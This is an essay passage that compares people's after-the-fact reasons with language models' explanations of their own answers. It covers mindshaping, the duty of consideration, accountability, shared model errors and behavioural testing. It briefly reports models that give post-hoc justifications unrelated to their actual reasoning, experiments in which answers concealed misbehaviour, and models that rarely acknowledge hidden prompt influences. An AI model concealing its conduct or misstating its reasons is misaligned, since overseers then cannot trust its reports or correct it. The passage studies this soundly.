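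### Reasons that guide later decisions

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, grants that people often misreport why they made a decision, but thinks the comparison with machines leaves out what people do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. If she then hires someone with just as little, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she tends to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Her stated reason may then be true of those decisions even if it was false of the first. Philosophers call this mindshaping.

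Some of Peters's evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. People who had defended a photograph they hadn't chosen chose it when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many adopted the opposite opinion and still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

A separate explanation tool such as LIME can't influence the model it explains. In Peters's example, a model predicts that a prisoner will reoffend partly because of his ethnicity. The tool attributes the prediction to his age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The model won't start using age as a result, so the explanation stays wrong unless a programmer corrects it.

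The experiments are good evidence that defending a choice can make people stick to it. They are weaker evidence that people stick to their reasons, because someone could choose the same photograph again for a different reason. Peters also infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons from how rarely others accuse them of inconsistency, but inconsistency is hard to notice across separate decisions. Researchers needed matched résumés to expose the bias in language models' interview decisions, and a recruiter's colleagues have nothing comparable. Mindshaping also comes too late to help the first applicant, who has already received a false account of why she was rejected.

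### The duty to consider a person's case

The person affected by a decision may be owed an explanation for reasons that don't depend on prediction. Some philosophers appeal to a duty of consideration, which decision-makers owe to the people their decisions affect. On one version of this idea, anyone deciding about a patient owes him proper attention to the facts of his case. A doctor who refuses him treatment on a model's advice, without knowing what the advice was based on, may not have given him that attention, even if the model is usually right.

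This changes the comparison, because the doctor has the same duty whether she relies on a model or on a hunch. That duty doesn't obviously require a mechanistic explanation in either case. To meet it, she would need to know which facts influenced the decision and be able to raise any that were overlooked. If she used a model, a behavioural test could often show her which facts influenced its answer.

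Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg doubt that people have a general right to an explanation. According to a summary from MINT Research (2025), with which both are affiliated, they think such a right is often unnecessary, unworkable or badly targeted, although explanations can sometimes matter. This view is compatible with the duty of consideration, since an explanation is only one way to show that somebody considered the case properly.

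### Comparing a person's account with a language model's

Most of these replies concern systems that output a label or a score, which a separate tool then explains. A language model gives its own reasons and answers questions about them, so the differences between people and machines need reexamining.

One difference between people and models is how closely their minds resemble the mind of the person hearing the explanation. Hill is willing to grant that AI systems are as transparent as people, but he rejects the second premise. He thinks the hidden part of human decision-making is safer because it is stable, much the same in everyone and familiar from long experience. His extreme example is an AI system that turns the universe into paper clips, which no person would choose to do. He also takes seriously the worry that AI systems will invent new ways of discriminating and of hiding it.

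People vary more than Hill allows, and their hidden processes have caused plenty of harm. But a person's account deserves more trust in one respect, because a clinician knows roughly how a colleague's account is likely to go wrong. If he is tired and has just seen three similar cases, she can allow for that. She can't make the same allowance for a model that contradicts itself when someone swaps the two places in a question. It is even harder because the model talks like a person. When Claude claimed to have carried the 1, it described the method its listener would have used. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) warns that people who mistake a model's post-hoc justification for its actual moral reasoning may trust the model too much and fail to notice when it is misaligned (pursuing the wrong aims).

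Accountability is another reason to trust a person's explanation over a model's, because a doctor who lies about her reasons can lose her job. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because people have motives to misbehave, and that machines have no such motives. Zerilli later added that the systems he was discussing weren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, so people could assume their good faith. That assumption is unsafe for language models, because OpenAI's experiments with confessions found answers that concealed misbehaviour, whether or not "motive" is the right word for the cause.

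The people who build and use a model can still answer for what it does, but they may face less pressure to do so. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* attributes the weaker outrage to people's belief that machines have no motive to be prejudiced. A patient treated unfairly by a model may therefore find fewer people willing to support his complaint.

Language models partly overcome Peters's objection about later conduct, because a reason that a model has written down can affect its later answers in the same conversation. The reason doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the software has saved it. For now, people are still more stable in this respect. A recruiter remembers what she said about the last applicant, whereas GPT-5.2 can defend a principle in one traffic dilemma and break it in the next. A hospital could compensate by copying an approved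 rule into the instructions for every request and testing whether the answers follow it. Developers can also train a model so that its explanations match its behaviour, though they have mostly shown this for narrow kinds of cue.

Recent philosophical work mostly denies that stating a reason is the same as being bound by it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model's outputs aren't its own commitments and that drawing tokens at random isn't choice. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. It argues that chatbots aren't full participants in a discussion because, although they adapt to what users write, they don't reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly. Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, holds that being answerable for a claim includes forming a commitment,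 keeping it over time, detecting conflicts with it and revising it.

The clinician can test much of Rousse's list. She can ask the model for a rule and check whether it follows it in new conversations. She can also show it two conflicting answers and see whether the correction lasts. A model that passed still wouldn't be morally responsible on Keshet's view, but she could rely on its stated rule in the cases she had tested, which is much of what Peters thinks we get from people's reasons.

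Another difference is that one model can make millions of decisions. Zerilli and colleagues don't think this justifies a higher standard. They point out that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that high stakes call for more transparency from people and machines alike. But a widely used model also makes its mistakes everywhere at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any doctor has a 5% chance of habitually missing heart disease in younger patients. If two doctors' habits are independent, the chance that a patient's first and second opinions both suffer from this is:

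0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If both doctors follow the same model, and the model has a 5% chance of the same fault, the chance that the fault affects both is also 5%. Real doctors share teachers and textbooks, so their errors aren't fully independent, but two copies of one model are far more alike. This means that a model's false account of an answer can mislead far more people than a doctor's, although it doesn't make the model's account any less likely to be true. It also means that a month spent investigating one model could benefit far more patients than a month spent investigating one doctor.

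The strongest point in the model's favour is that people can run it again with different inputs. A clinician can change the patient's age and see within minutes whether the model's answer changes, and researchers with access to the weights can also alter its activations. Nobody can test a doctor's diagnosis this way, because she cannot be returned to the moment before she made it. A clinician who has run such checks may have better grounds for believing the model's account of its answer than for believing a colleague's, but the mere possibility of checking is no reason to believe it.

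Models may also respond better than people to direct questions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that 11 models acknowledged influences in their prompts only 20.7% of the time by default, but 100% of the time when instructed to. The shoppers in the stockings study, by contrast, denied that position had affected them even when interviewers asked about it. But a model could score 100% by listing every hint it finds in the prompt. The instruction helps explain an answer only if the model also leaves out hints that had no effect.

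### Two conclusions from human confabulation

Someone who points out that people also make up reasons afterwards may be arguing either that we shouldn't require a mechanistic explanation of a model's answer or that we can trust the model's own explanation.

Zerilli and colleagues defend a version of the view that models should not be held to a higher standard of explanation than people. This view has some force, because hospitals are right to let doctors practise even though nobody can trace a diagnosis through a doctor's brain. But that is partly because doctors have passed exams, have a record of results and work with colleagues who can question them. The comparison justifies using a model without a mechanistic explanation only where the model has equivalent safeguards.

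The evidence about people counts against the second conclusion. The experiments show that sincere and plausible reasons can misstate what caused a decision, and if models are like people, their reasons can be wrong in the same way. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses the comparison as a warning. It describes patients with brain damage who sincerely give false explanations of what they did, and suggests that models may do something similar when they explain themselves without access to the causes. Some experiments have found reports that depend on a model's internal states, so "without access" may be too strong as a general claim. Even so, learning that people confabulate gives a listener a reason to trust people's explanations less, without making a model's explanations more trustworthy.

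Models and people may also make different kinds of errors when explaining themselves. People seem to report best on things they noticed and deliberately weighed, but a model's explanations may not be reliable in the same circumstances, even if the wording is similar.

Zerilli and colleagues recommended explanations that come from outside the system, usually from varying its inputs. They did not ask anyone to trust self-explanations. To tell the driver how his night-time mileage affected his price, the insurer has to find out what price the algorithm would have set if he had driven less at night. That is a behavioural test reported in everyday language. A language model's self-explanation is also in everyday language, but it may not have been checked against anything. By Zerilli and colleagues' standard, it isn't good enough until people know that it predicts what the model will do.

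In practice, either conclusion can also hold without the other. A clinic that uses a model only to sort messages, and keeps checking samples of the results, can ignore the model's stated reasons and do without a mechanistic explanation. An engineer repairing a model may need a mechanistic explanation even if the model's report that age decided the diagnosis is accurate, because she has to find which part of the computation to change.

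Evidence that people confabulate could equally lead hospitals to ask more of people. Hospitals could have doctors record their criteria before seeing a patient's file, or compare a doctor's decisions on matched cases, as researchers do with models. Zerilli and colleagues would not object in principle, since they want the strictest auditing where the stakes are highest, whether a person or a machine decides.
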